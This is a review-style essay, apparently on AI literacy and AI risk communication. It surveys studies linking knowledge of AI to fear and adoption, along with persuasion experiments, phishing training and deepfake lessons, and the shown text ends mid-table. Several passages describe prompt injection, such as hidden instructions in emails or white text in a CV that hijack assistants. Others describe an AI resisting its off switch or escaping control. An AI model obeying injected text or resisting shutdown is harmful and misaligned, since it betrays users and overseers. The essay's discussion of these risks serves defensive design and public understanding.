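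Even so, Sturgis and colleagues found the link again in interviews with 149,014 people in 144 countries, at 0.16, and it was positive everywhere except Morocco. But their knowledge measure was crude. It had three questions, one of which asked respondents how well they had understood a definition of science that the interviewer had just read out. Both studies also measured whether people think well of science, and people who do can still worry about it. For example, someone can expect AI to cure diseases and still fear that it will escape human control.

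### Test scores and fear of AI

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, offer the most direct test on AI. In one of their studies, 1,000 people answered 17 multiple-choice questions about AI and rated four fears, including that AI would turn against humans and that it would make them obsolete. Each extra right answer went with 0.09 points less fear on a scale from 1 to 7. The published statistics also give the correlation:

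r = t / √(t² + df) = −3.56 / √(3.56² + 998) ≈ −0.11

Here t is the slope divided by its standard error, and df is the number of participants minus two. The relationship is in the direction the deficit model predicts, but test scores account for only about 1% of the differences in fear.

*The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation* (Yan, Morrow and colleagues, 2025) reports less conclusive results from an August 2023 survey of 1,000 American adults. In the survey, 83% were concerned that AI could spread misinformation during the 2024 presidential election. The researchers tested knowledge with a single question about the latest version of ChatGPT, which 21% answered correctly. The odds of being concerned were 0.66 times as high for those who answered correctly, roughly the difference between 83% and 77%. But the margin of error ran from 0.40 to 1.05, so there may have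 been no difference.

People who came across AI news more often were more concerned, with each step up a seven-step frequency scale multiplying the odds of concern by 1.28. Yan and colleagues reasonably regard news exposure as a more reliable predictor than knowledge, but their only test of knowledge was a question about a version number, which is a poor measure. They also counted "don't know" answers as not concerned, which could have made poorly informed people look less concerned than they were.

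In their review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dreksler and colleagues found that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic about it but can be more worried about certain risks or uses. This could be because knowledge changes what people worry about. Someone who learns how a chatbot works might stop fearing that it secretly hates people and start fearing what it will do with a stranger's email.

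### Test scores and willingness to use AI

The studies mostly found that people who knew more about AI were less keen to use it, which is the opposite of what we would expect if knowledge reduced fear. In four polls by Tully and colleagues, however, between 64% and 74% of respondents predicted that better-informed people would be keener, and all 36 executives they questioned at a European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at customers who knew more about AI. The correlations in the table come from applying the formula above to the published statistics.

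| Participants | What the researchers measured | Correlation with test score |
|---|---|---|
| 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use a chatbot for written assignments | −0.23 |
| 401 online workers | Use of AI tools in the past six months | −0.28 |
| 1,006 Americans, matched to the population | Preference for AI over a person for five tasks | −0.32 |
| 1,000 members of Prolific | Readiness to adopt AI products | −0.07 |
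| 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a person for 26 tasks | −0.19 |

The researchers measured fear of AI in the same Prolific members. Low scorers were more afraid of AI but also slightly more willing to adopt it, so a person's fear is a poor predictor of what they will do.

Tully and colleagues' explanation is that AI seems magical to people who do not know how it works, and that their awe makes them want to use it. People are less impressed by a program that predicts which jokes will be funny if they know it does so by matching patterns, without any sense of humour. As this explanation predicts, low scorers in the researchers' last study were keener than high scorers on AI for tasks that seem to need human qualities, but less keen on it for tasks that don't.

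Careless answers could produce much the same pattern. Participants who click at random do badly on the test, and their ratings average out to the middle of every scale. In the study of past use, the average answer was about 1.8 on a scale from 1 to 5, so someone clicking at random, with an average of 3, would look like an unusually heavy user of AI. If each test question had four options, about 19 such people among the 401 would be enough to create a correlation of −0.28 where none existed. Random clicking could also create the reversal in the last study if attentive participants mostly preferred people for one set of tasks and AI for the other.

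Tully and colleagues used attention checks in these studies, and the result for undergraduates held whether or not they excluded students who failed. Carelessness is therefore only a possible explanation. But very few careless participants would be enough, so the larger correlations in the table deserve some caution.

### Why the direction is unclear

Even a strong correlation would not show that knowledge reduces fear, because people who fear AI may avoid it and so learn less about it. Fear may also lead some people, perhaps specialists, to read more about it.

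Education alone could also produce the link. Markus and colleagues found that participants with a university degree answered 31 of the 51 questions on their AI literacy test correctly, compared with 27 for those without. Graduates also tend to have different jobs and incomes, and so different reasons to fear AI. Tully and colleagues tested some alternative explanations of this kind. In the study of past use, the link remained after they adjusted for general knowledge, a reasonable stand-in for education.

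Researchers sometimes write as though they had shown that knowledge changes concern. *Artificial Intelligence Competence of K-12 Students Shapes Their AI Risk Perception* (2025) makes a causal claim in its title, but it compares the concerns of schoolchildren who rated their own competence high with those of children who rated it lower. The ratings averaged 16.8 out of 20, so many children in the "low" group still rated themselves fairly high. Only an experiment that taught a randomly chosen group about AI and left the others untaught could show whether knowledge has this effect.

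### The illusion of explanatory depth

People may not notice gaps in their knowledge. In 2002 the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil proposed that people think they understand how things work until asked to explain them, and named this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their basic experiment, in which participants rated their understanding of 48 items such as zippers and can openers, wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, and then rated themselves again, giving lower ratings. The illusion was stronger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

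One likely cause is that people mistake knowing how to use a thing for knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that everyday language encourages this. Someone connecting a phone to a wireless speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. Chatbots make the same mistake easy, because anyone who can type can use one.

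Elsayed and Verheyen (2024), in *ChatGPT and the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, tested whether 170 students, none of whom majored in computer science, overestimated how well they understood ChatGPT. About half tried to explain, step by step, how ChatGPT produces its answers, and then rated their own understanding lower than before. The rest read a university's warning against submitting AI-written text, and their ratings rose, although the warning did not explain how ChatGPT works. About 36% of the explanations described what ChatGPT does or how to use it, along the lines of "I ask it questions and it answers me."

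Finding out how little they understood did not make the students less willing to submit ChatGPT's text as their own. Their willingness was already low, at 2.9 on a scale from 1 to 7, so it had little room to fall. Elsayed and Verheyen also excluded students who gave empty or nonsensical explanations, such as "I know how it works", and who may have had the strongest illusion of understanding. The study did not measure fear of AI, so it cannot show whether losing the illusion makes people more or less worried.

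It also found, incidentally, that before the task, students who thought they understood ChatGPT better were more willing to submit its text (a correlation of 0.40). Among Tully and colleagues' undergraduates, those who scored better on a test were less willing to use a chatbot for assignments. The samples and questions differed, but self-rated and tested knowledge may have opposite effects on willingness to use chatbots for assignments, which matters for all surveys that use self-ratings.

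People also have this illusion about human experts, and more strongly than about AI. In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) asked people how well they understood the way a judge, or an algorithm, assesses whether a defendant will reoffend. People who had not yet tried to explain the process rated their understanding at 5.4 out of 7 for the judge and 4.0 for the algorithm. Those who had tried gave ratings of 3.2 and 3.0, about two points lower for the judge and one point lower for the algorithm, which nearly closed the gap between them. Bonezzi and colleagues found the same pattern for recruiters and radiologists, and attributed it partly to people's tendency to assume that others think as they do.

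In experiments with 2,699 people, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge found in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* that patients were reluctant to use medical AI partly because they found algorithms hard to understand, and partly because they wrongly believed they understood how doctors make decisions. Some of the unease about AI as a "black box" therefore comes from people overestimating how well they understand each other.

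The explanation task may not work quite as Rozenblit and Keil supposed. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports three experiments in which explaining one thing, such as a zipper, made people less sure that they understood something unrelated, such as how snow forms. The task may therefore have just made Elsayed and Verheyen's students more modest about their understanding in general, rather than showing them a particular gap in their knowledge of ChatGPT.

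### Voters and experts

Most people who trust a radiologist could not explain how to read a scan, but their trust is usually justified. *Managing evidence in food safety and nutrition* links the illusion of understanding to life in a "community of knowledge", in which people fail to distinguish their own knowledge from other people's. This mistake does little harm as long as someone does understand and the others can find that person.

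On this view, citizens do not need to understand prompt injection any more than they need to understand how bridges are built. They can have good grounds for concern without knowing how the harm would occur. Residents below a dam are right to worry when they hear that its engineers disagree about whether it will hold, even if the residents have never studied hydraulics. Likewise, a voter who learns that the median AI researcher puts the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5% has a reason to want precautions. Requiring people to give a technical explanation first would exclude nearly everyone from the debate, including most legislators.

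Relying on experts works best when they agree and have nothing to gain from the answer. AI researchers disagree widely about catastrophic risk, and many of the best-informed researchers work for companies that sell AI, so voters have to decide which of them to believe. Technical knowledge would help with this less than its advocates suppose, because researchers disagree despite having far more of it than most voters could acquire. Asking who pays an expert and whether the expert's past forecasts came true would probably help more.

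Knowing how a risk works does matter when voters choose a remedy. Suppose a legislature is considering two laws on AI assistants. One would fine companies whose products obey instructions hidden in emails (a form of prompt injection), and the other would require a person to approve every payment an assistant makes. Two voters might be equally worried but prefer different laws. A voter who thinks of prompt injection as an ordinary software bug will prefer the fine, expecting companies to fix the bug. A voter who knows that language models cannot reliably tell instructions from other text will see that no company can yet promise a complete fix, and may prefer the approval rule.

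Journalists and legislators' advisers can supply this kind of knowledge when a decision comes up, so not every voter needs to have it. Still, somebody has to make the argument in public, and enough people have to follow it. Dreksler and colleagues note that some of the ways society might adapt to AI risks will need public understanding and support to work.

### Users and product design

The case for teaching users starts from *automation bias*, the tendency to accept whatever an automated system produces. Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon cite Strauß's argument that people need to know AI's limits to resist this bias. Users make decisions that designers can't make for them, such as whether to give an assistant access to their bank account or believe its summary of a contract.

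Learning how AI works might also protect people from hype by making AI seem less magical, but it might convince them that AI can do more than they had thought. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) warns that advertising the "magic" of AI may lead consumers to overestimate it. Tully and colleagues' results support only part of this. People with lower test scores did find AI more magical, but they rated it as less capable than people with higher scores did (the correlation between test scores and perceived capability was 0.15).

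The opposing case is that users cannot stop these attacks, however well they understand the danger. Even an expert cannot see instructions written in white text on a white page. In the HAT-Lab experiment, neither confident participants nor IT professionals did better than the rest, and even with an interrupting alert, people correctly described the attack in only 17% of cases. If 1,000 hijacked assistants each tried to send money to a criminal, and users stopped only 17% of the payments, about 830 would go through. Software that blocked payments to any new recipient until the user had confirmed the account by telephone would stop nearly all of them, even if the user had never heard of prompt injection.

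Design also has drawbacks. Confirming every payment is tedious, and designers can block only the harms they foresee. Some proposals also assume that users will cooperate. In Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* (2025), the researcher Fernandes suggested that AI tools could ask users to explain their reasoning, so that they see they know less than they think. That might make people humbler, but Elsayed and Verheyen's students became humbler without changing their plans.

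A better approach is to make checking easier. According to research summarised in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, AI explanations help mainly when they let users verify the answer, and can otherwise raise users' confidence without improving their judgement. A hiring assistant that praises a candidate's experience in mathematics should therefore link to the line in the CV that mentions it. If the link leads to a blank part of the page, the recruiter can see that the CV contains hidden text meant to manipulate the assistant.

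The recruiter needs to know about hiring, not language models, to use such a link. Similarly, Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that people without medical training tended to trust an AI system's diagnostic advice even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to recognise its mistakes. Knowledge of the subject may protect users better than knowledge of AI, at least when the harm is visible in the answer.

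When the risk is not visible, users need to understand that an assistant may follow instructions contained in anything it reads. From this they can work out that an assistant which reads strangers' emails should not also be able to send money. No product can entirely replace that judgement as long as users choose what to connect. It requires far less knowledge than most people mean by technical understanding, and learning about adversarial examples or the mathematics of training would add little to it.

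### Employees

A private user of AI mostly risks their own money and secrets, but an employee can put customers, patients or colleagues at risk, who had no say and cannot protect themselves. This makes a stronger case for requiring employees to learn something about the risks, much as employers require company van drivers to have a licence.

Employees need different levels of understanding depending on their role. The person who decides which files an assistant may open, and what it may do without approval, needs to understand the mechanism well. An administrator who assumed that a privately hosted model was safe, for instance, might let it read incoming mail and change customer records. That one mistake could undo the caution of every employee who used the system. A receptionist who uses the same assistant to arrange meetings needs only a rule about what not to connect, a habit of checking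 unusual results, and the name of someone to tell.

This division of labour fails if employees connect tools that the administrator does not know about. Some of the British workers Grosse and Ebert surveyed had connected a chatbot to another program, but the survey did not establish how many had permission. An employee who does this without asking takes over the administrator's job and needs the same knowledge to do it safely. An employer can reduce that need by blocking unapproved connections and offering an approved tool good enough that people want to use it.

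## What talks, articles and campaign messages change

Few people will ever take a course on AI risk, but many will read an article, watch a video or hear a talk about it. Several teams have tested the effects of such brief exposure, usually by asking people how likely a catastrophe is before and after they see the material. This method can detect a change in belief or worry, but not whether people understand the danger better, because a reader who follows the argument and one who simply trusts a famous scientist may raise their estimates by the same amount.

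### News items and videos

The Existential Risk Observatory did some of the earliest work of this kind. In its first experiment, published in 2023, 500 American and Dutch adults recruited through Prolific were split into ten groups of 50, and each group saw a different news article or video. These included a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie and a 500-word explainer from the news site Vox. Before and after seeing the item, participants answered the Observatory's usual question about three possible causes of extinction and estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and 40% of participants either moved AI up their list or added it.

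A follow-up in April 2023 tested seven new items on 350 Americans. An Economist item on how to stop AI going rogue had the largest effect on the list measure, with 52% of its audience naming AI for the first time or ranking it higher. Two Fox News items had the smallest, at around 30%. Worry rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The Observatory suggested that trusted outlets have more influence, since over 80% of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNN, CNBC and Time, compared with 55% and 62% for the two Fox groups. But the items also differed in content. One Fox item, a video of the White House responding to concerns about AI, raised the average estimate of the chance of extinction about as much as the Economist item did. To separate the effect of trust from that of content, researchers would have to show people the same text under different outlets' names.

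The list measure also counts changes in only one direction. If ten people in a hundred moved AI up their list for no particular reason and ten moved it down, the Observatory would count awareness as having risen in 10% of them. People who have just watched a video about AI and extinction are also likely to mention AI when asked about extinction. No group answered the questions twice without seeing an item, so nobody knows how much of the change the items caused.

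These experiments measured belief and worry. One part, reported in *Unveiling the American public opinion on AI moratorium*, also measured support for a six-month pause in training more powerful models. The experiments did not test whether readers of the Vox explainer could repeat its argument, and they measured only immediate effects. The results are now dated, since participants had seen little or nothing of today's AI systems. Existential Risk Observatory has since continued its awareness surveys, most recently in *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, while other researchers have run experiments with control groups.

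### Experiments with a control group

Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* ("x-risk" means existential risk) describes an experiment for a master's degree at Oxford that randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three groups each read a different version of an article explaining that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One version emphasized the dangers, one emphasized promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope. The fourth group was a control.

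The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. In the control group, 2% gave existential risk from AI the highest rating on a seven-point scale, compared with 9% of those who read the frightening article. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, though not reliably higher than among readers of the other two. People who thought regulation would work were more likely to support it, and the hopeful article gave readers more reason to think it would. The frightening article had the strongest effect on support for a pause in development.

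Johanna tested many things without firm hypotheses, and so asks readers to treat the results with caution. Each tone was also represented by only one article, so some other difference between the texts could explain the results. For instance, readers found the frightening article less credible. The survey measured perceived risk, support for policies and the intention to find out more. The hopeful and frightening articles raised that intention slightly, but the survey did not test how well readers had understood either route to catastrophe.

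Much larger experiments have since tested shorter messages. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three of them, run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They tested some critics' claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. Participants saw five headlines with opening sentences about extinction, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group saw none.

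The three studies found no consistent sign that extinction headlines lowered ratings of present harms. In the first, the headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5, and ratings for present harms by 0.18. In the second, people who saw the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a scale from 1 to 10, as the critics would predict, but this result narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of tests. The larger third study found no such drop.

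The effect on beliefs about catastrophe was real but small, and its size depended on the answer scale. In the third study, the headlines moved ratings by 0.25 points on the five-point scale and by 0.31 on the ten-point scale. As a share of the distance between the lowest and highest answers, that is

0.25 / 4 ≈ 6% and 0.31 / 9 ≈ 3%

and the second result was not significant after correction. Hoes and Gilardi measured only beliefs about what AI could do, how likely it was and how much it would matter. Five headlines could hardly have taught anybody how a system might escape human control, so the experiments show that beliefs can move a little without any explanation at all.

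Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave people much more to read in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*. They mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that models "think", affects how readers see AI, and found little or no immediate effect. To check that reading could change opinions at all, they gave another group a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks. One article compared AI's possible power with that of nuclear weapons.

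After reading this packet, the 97 people in the analysis had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. It was unclear whether they had become more worried about losing control of AI. The result on AI's effect on society is the most solid, because participants answered the same question before and after reading. For safety testing and loss of control, the researchers asked different questions before and after, so part of any change could come from the questions. The other groups read neutral texts and answered the same two sets of questions, so they could have served as a comparison, but Hou and colleagues tested for change only in the Doomsday group.

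This study came closest to testing knowledge. After each article, participants took a nine-question reading test, and the researchers excluded anyone who got fewer than seven right. In the Doomsday group, 97 out of 100 passed. But the test only checked whether people had read the text. Nobody took it before reading or some weeks later, and the outcomes the study measured were opinions.

Specialists' opinions seem harder to change. In the survey of AI experts, Field also randomly gave each participant one of four short readings and asked about their beliefs before and after. The readings included an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a magazine article that avoided AGI and served as a baseline. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per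 text. A comparison between two groups of that size can reliably detect only large differences, of about 0.85 standard deviations or more, so the readings may have had moderate effects that Field could not detect. The survey also did not test whether the readings improved participants' understanding of the arguments.

### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a public event at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes. The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models might grasp human values better because they learn from human writing. Audience questions followed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026)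 compares the answers of 89 people who completed the same survey before and after the event.

Participants chose a range for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer was 40–60% before the event and 60–80% afterwards. Kestin and Soares use the midpoints to report this as a rise from 50% to 70%. This overstates the change, because the ranges are so wide that the median jumps by 20 points as soon as the middle answer moves up one range. The mean rose by 6.4 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 participants, 29 chose a higher range, six chose a lower one and 54 kept the same one.

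The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%. It had little room to rise, but the share who agreed strongly grew from 73% to 85%.

The less people had heard about the subject before, the more they moved:

| Previous exposure to the arguments | People | Chose a higher range | Chose a lower range | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
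| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One further person had heard nothing.) The result in the last row depends on two people who lowered their estimates, so it isn't evidence that experts found the case weak. The pattern in the other rows is more convincing, but it has at least two explanations. Newcomers may have heard good arguments for the first time, or they may have had less settled opinions and would have moved towards the view of any confident speaker, including one who thought the danger was exaggerated.

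The audience had chosen to attend an event about a book with an alarming title. Before Soares spoke, their median estimate was already 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. The 70% and 96% are therefore weak evidence of what other people would think after the same talk. People already sympathetic to an argument may accept it more readily, but a less worried audience would have had more room to raise its estimates.

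Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second, and some may have left because the talk did not impress them. If all 40 had stayed and kept their original opinions, the mean rise would have been

6.4 × 89 / 129 ≈ 4.4 points

The study also had no control group, so it cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering the same questions twice or wanting to give the answer the event seemed to call for. The survey was anonymous, which reduces the pressure to give that answer but does not remove it. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits, but Soares was also assessing his own talk.

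The survey measured belief, confidence and priorities, but did not test knowledge of how AI might escape control. Confidence rose most among people who had heard only a little about the subject, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. People who raised their estimate also tended to become more confident in it. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that these people had updated their beliefs, but it could equally reflect a persuasive speaker. Elsayed and Verheyen's experiment with ChatGPT showed that rising confidence is poor evidence of learning.

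### Messages that make people act

Campaigners often want signatures, calls to legislators and votes. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which messages about AI would best produce them. Two of the four authors work at the Seismic Foundation, which tries to engage the public on AI risk. The study used 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In October 2025, the researchers showed each of 1,063 Americans 15 sets of four messages, drawn at random, and asked which message in each set would make them most likely to act and which least likely.

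A message scores well in such a test if people choose it as the best more often than as the worst. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth.

Because respondents have to choose between messages, their answers can rank the messages but can't show whether any of them works. Even if all 18 made people keener to act, one would still come last. Each theme also has only three messages, so one can skew its average. An unpopular message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real lowered the average for mental health, and a badly written message about extinction could have done the same for that theme. Even the winning theme may not lead to action. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared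 deeply about jobs but rarely linked politics to the threat to their own work, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction do badly:

- People avoid thinking about their own death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people defensive and more attached to what they already believe, so they dismiss the message.
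- People underestimate exponential growth. If something doubles every six months, it grows 1,024-fold in five years (2^10). Someone who expects the first six months' increase to repeat ten times would predict only an 11-fold rise. A forecast in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors will therefore seem far-fetched.
- People engage more easily with information that relates to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

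The researchers acknowledge that they inferred these explanations from work on other subjects and did not test them on AI. Their results don't fit the first explanation well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind, yet they did better than messages about extinction. The children's theme came second, even though focus groups discussing it kept returning to two teenagers who had killed themselves after long involvement with chatbots. The growth explanation could apply to a detailed scenario of runaway progress, but it applies less obviously to a one-sentence appeal. The third explanation fits better, and so does a simpler one, that people think job losses are more likely than extinction. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's study thought AI was much more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe, but rated the potential impact of the two about equally.

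Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) also suggests that concrete events influence people's views. The firm held focus groups in July and August 2026 in which participants recorded their reactions to a script as they listened. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In August, the firm replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face breach. Most participants had not heard of the breach, many were horrified, and talk of catastrophe no longer seemed like scaremongering to them.

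Engagious gives no figures for this change, and it had also altered other parts of the script, adding an acknowledgement that the danger sounds like science fiction. The breach was also in the news between the two rounds. The comparison is therefore suggestive at best. Engagious also found that participants in July supported all six proposed policies, such as government testing and an emergency off switch, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. This suggests that people don't have to believe in catastrophe before they support such policies.

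### Mobilising and informing

A message can mobilise people without improving their understanding of how AI fails. Someone who hears "AI could take your job" may call a senator, but will be no better at explaining or recognising a prompt injection. Neither Trippenbach and colleagues nor Engagious tested people's knowledge of how AI fails. The Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026, and its main outcome did not measure this knowledge either. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes that outcome as "willingness to act" on different AI harms.

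Building public pressure can conflict with giving people an accurate picture of the risks. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend vivid stories of present harms, regardless of how common those harms are, as a way to make AI a political issue. But they also point out that people judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind, so reports of a chatbot-related suicide may make such deaths seem more common than they are.

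The researchers would argue that the resulting laws matter more than public understanding. Rules that legislators adopt to protect children, such as independent audits and safety testing before release, could also reduce the risk of a catastrophe, and voters don't need to understand the connection to benefit. This is a reasonable political strategy, though the researchers admit that it might produce only minor measures such as age limits. If it succeeded, that wouldn't show that the public understood the risk.

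Explaining a danger might still be a good way to persuade people of it. After talking with sceptics, Wilson (*Effective AI Outreach*) had the impression that most of them did not know what the risks were, rather than disagreeing about them. To find out what works, Wilson gave 100 Americans one of four texts to read, each about three minutes long. One reported experts' concern, one explained why a system might take its goals literally and seek power to achieve them, one used an analogy about an eight-year-old to convey what superintelligence would mean, and one told a story in which people gradually lose control.

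Afterwards, 79% said that their text had made them more concerned. Three of the five answer options were degrees of "more concerned" and only one was "less concerned", so even random answers would have shown an increase 60% of the time. Twenty of the participants were Wilson's friends and family, and no group went without a text for comparison.

The explanation of mechanisms produced the smallest average rise in concern, 1.24 on a scale from −1 to 3, and the story produced the largest, 1.88. With only 25 readers per text, the differences between the four texts could easily be due to chance. If they are real, writers who choose whatever worries people most will tend to drop the explanations. Wilson asked only about concern and support for regulation, so we don't know whether readers understood the explanation.

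Research on chatbots gives another reason to test understanding separately. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that talking to a chatbot made people believe less misinformation but did not give them lasting skill at telling true claims from false ones. In earlier experiments it reviews, such conversations worked only when the chatbot supplied evidence against a person's belief. People can therefore change their minds because of good evidence and still be unable to judge the next claim alone. None of this work concerned AI risk, but a convincing article about a runaway AI could also change readers' beliefs without helping them judge other claims.

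No published experiment appears to have measured whether people know the mechanisms behind catastrophic AI risk weeks after hearing a talk, reading an article or talking to a chatbot about it. Most of the studies above didn't follow up even on participants' beliefs. A simple test could randomly assign people to read either an explanation of instrumental convergence or an unrelated article, then ask both groups a month later why a system built to book hotel rooms might interfere with its off switch. Readers who answered that the system would be afraid to die would have remembered the danger without understanding the argument. Large experiments can include factual questions, as Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) did in a study of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, although their questions were about automation and the economy.

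## What lessons, games and simulated attacks teach

Teachers and employers have more time with people than an article writer does, and many test what people can do afterwards. The best trials, however, are about fake emails and fake photographs. The evidence that people learn gets weaker as the teaching gets closer to attacks on AI systems themselves, such as prompt injection.

### Fake phishing emails at work

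*Phishing* means sending deceptive messages to get people to click a harmful link or hand over a password. Many employers train staff by sending fake phishing emails, and anyone who clicks the link sees a page explaining the mistake. Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested this method on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare provider, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025).

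The provider randomly divided the employees into five groups of about 3,950, and each employee received one fake email a month for eight months in 2023. In four of the groups, employees who clicked saw a training page, and each group had a different kind. The page gave either general advice or advice about that particular email, and had either text to read or questions to answer. Employees in the control group who clicked saw only an error message.

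Averaged over the ten emails in the study, 13.8% of the control group clicked, compared with 12.0% of the trained groups. The difference (1.7 percentage points before rounding) is too large to be chance but makes little practical difference to an employer, because an attacker may need only one click. Suppose an attacker sends such an email to 20 employees, who decide independently. The chance that at least one of them clicks is

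1 − (1 − 0.138)^20 ≈ 95% without training

1 − (1 − 0.120)^20 ≈ 92% with training

The wording of the email mattered far more than the training. A message about an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of recipients, while one about a change in vacation policy fooled 30.8%. An employer that sent the vacation email in January and the password email in August would see clicks fall by more than 90%, and could easily attribute the drop to training that had no effect. Only a control group that gets the same emails without the training can rule out this mistake.

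The effect was small partly because few people saw the training. In a typical month about 10% of employees clicked, so the other 90% received no training from that month's exercise. For most of the study, the majority of employees in the "trained" groups had never clicked and so had never seen a training page. The 1.7 points therefore measure the effect of the whole programme, and the effect on employees who did see a page may have been larger.

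Employees who saw a page mostly ignored it: over half of the visits ended within ten seconds, and only 24% of the sessions were completed. The odds of clicking again were 19% lower for people who completed a session with questions than for people who were offered one but didn't complete it. Answering questions may teach people something, or careful employees may be more likely to finish. Ho and colleagues lean towards the first explanation because completing the text-only pages brought no such benefit. But answering questions takes more effort than scrolling down a page, so it may also select more strongly for careful people.

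The provider also required all staff to take a general security course once a year. Employees who had finished it within the past month clicked about as often as those who were more than a year out of date. Any benefit from the course evidently didn't depend on having taken it recently, but because everyone had taken it at some point, this comparison can't show whether it helped at all.

Other large trials have been no more encouraging. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a 15-month study of about 14,000 employees by Lain and colleagues, found that employees who were trained after a click later failed more often than those who were not. A smaller study by the same team, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found a small benefit from training, but emails that only warned of consequences for failing again worked just as well. The benefit may therefore have come from reminding people that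 phishing exists. The study also found that training could make employees overconfident, and that rewards did not help.

Earlier studies had reported much better results, mostly with volunteers who knew they were there to learn, and who in one study spent 15 minutes on the material. Even these gains faded, according to the research that Ho and colleagues review. Security quiz scores rose right after a course but fell back to their old level within four to five months, and within a month in one study.

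### From suspicious emails to trusted assistants

Some of this probably applies to training about AI agents. Employees who close a page about phishing after a few seconds have no obvious reason to read one about prompt injection more carefully. How well an injection is made is also likely to matter more than the employee's earlier training, as it did with phishing emails.

The skill of spotting phishing carries over less well to prompt injection. A phishing email has to fool the employee, who can check the sender's address and the link, but a prompt injection has to work only on the AI assistant. The employee then reads a summary that looks like any other. Years of training have taught office workers to distrust strangers, not a program they chose and instructed themselves. A cautious employee might even paste a suspicious email into an AI assistant to ask whether it is safe, which is a sensible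 check for phishing but gives any hidden instructions in the email a chance to take effect.

It is also harder to say who has failed. An employer could plant a harmless instruction in a shared document and see which assistants obeyed it, but an employee whose assistant obeyed might have done nothing wrong. A fair exercise would have to test the employee's own decisions, such as which accounts to connect or whether to approve an action. Deciding whether to approve an action is most like judging a phishing email, because a request to send a certain file to a certain address gives the employee something to check. Training might improve how carefully people check it.

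Li and colleagues propose using HAT-Lab's simulated attacks for training, but no published trial appears to have trained ordinary users to resist prompt injection and then tested whether they could.

### Learning to spot deepfakes

Trials on *deepfakes* (realistic images, video or sound made or altered with AI) are closer to the subject in that participants judge something an AI system produced. But they still concern people deceived by AI rather than attacks on AI systems.

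*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five short lessons with no lesson. The analysis covers 1,112 Americans, about 185 in each group. After the lesson, participants judged 15 images, ten of them fake. Two weeks later, 764 of the participants judged 15 new images.

| Lesson | Fakes recognised, same day | Fakes recognised, two weeks later | Real photographs recognised, same day |
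|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 63.5% | 84.0% |
| Written tips on common errors, such as merged fingers | 68.8% | 68.1% | 83.0% |
| The same tips with example images | 74.3% | 68.4% | 80.0% |
| A timed game of finding the errors | 65.7% | 61.5% | 81.4% |
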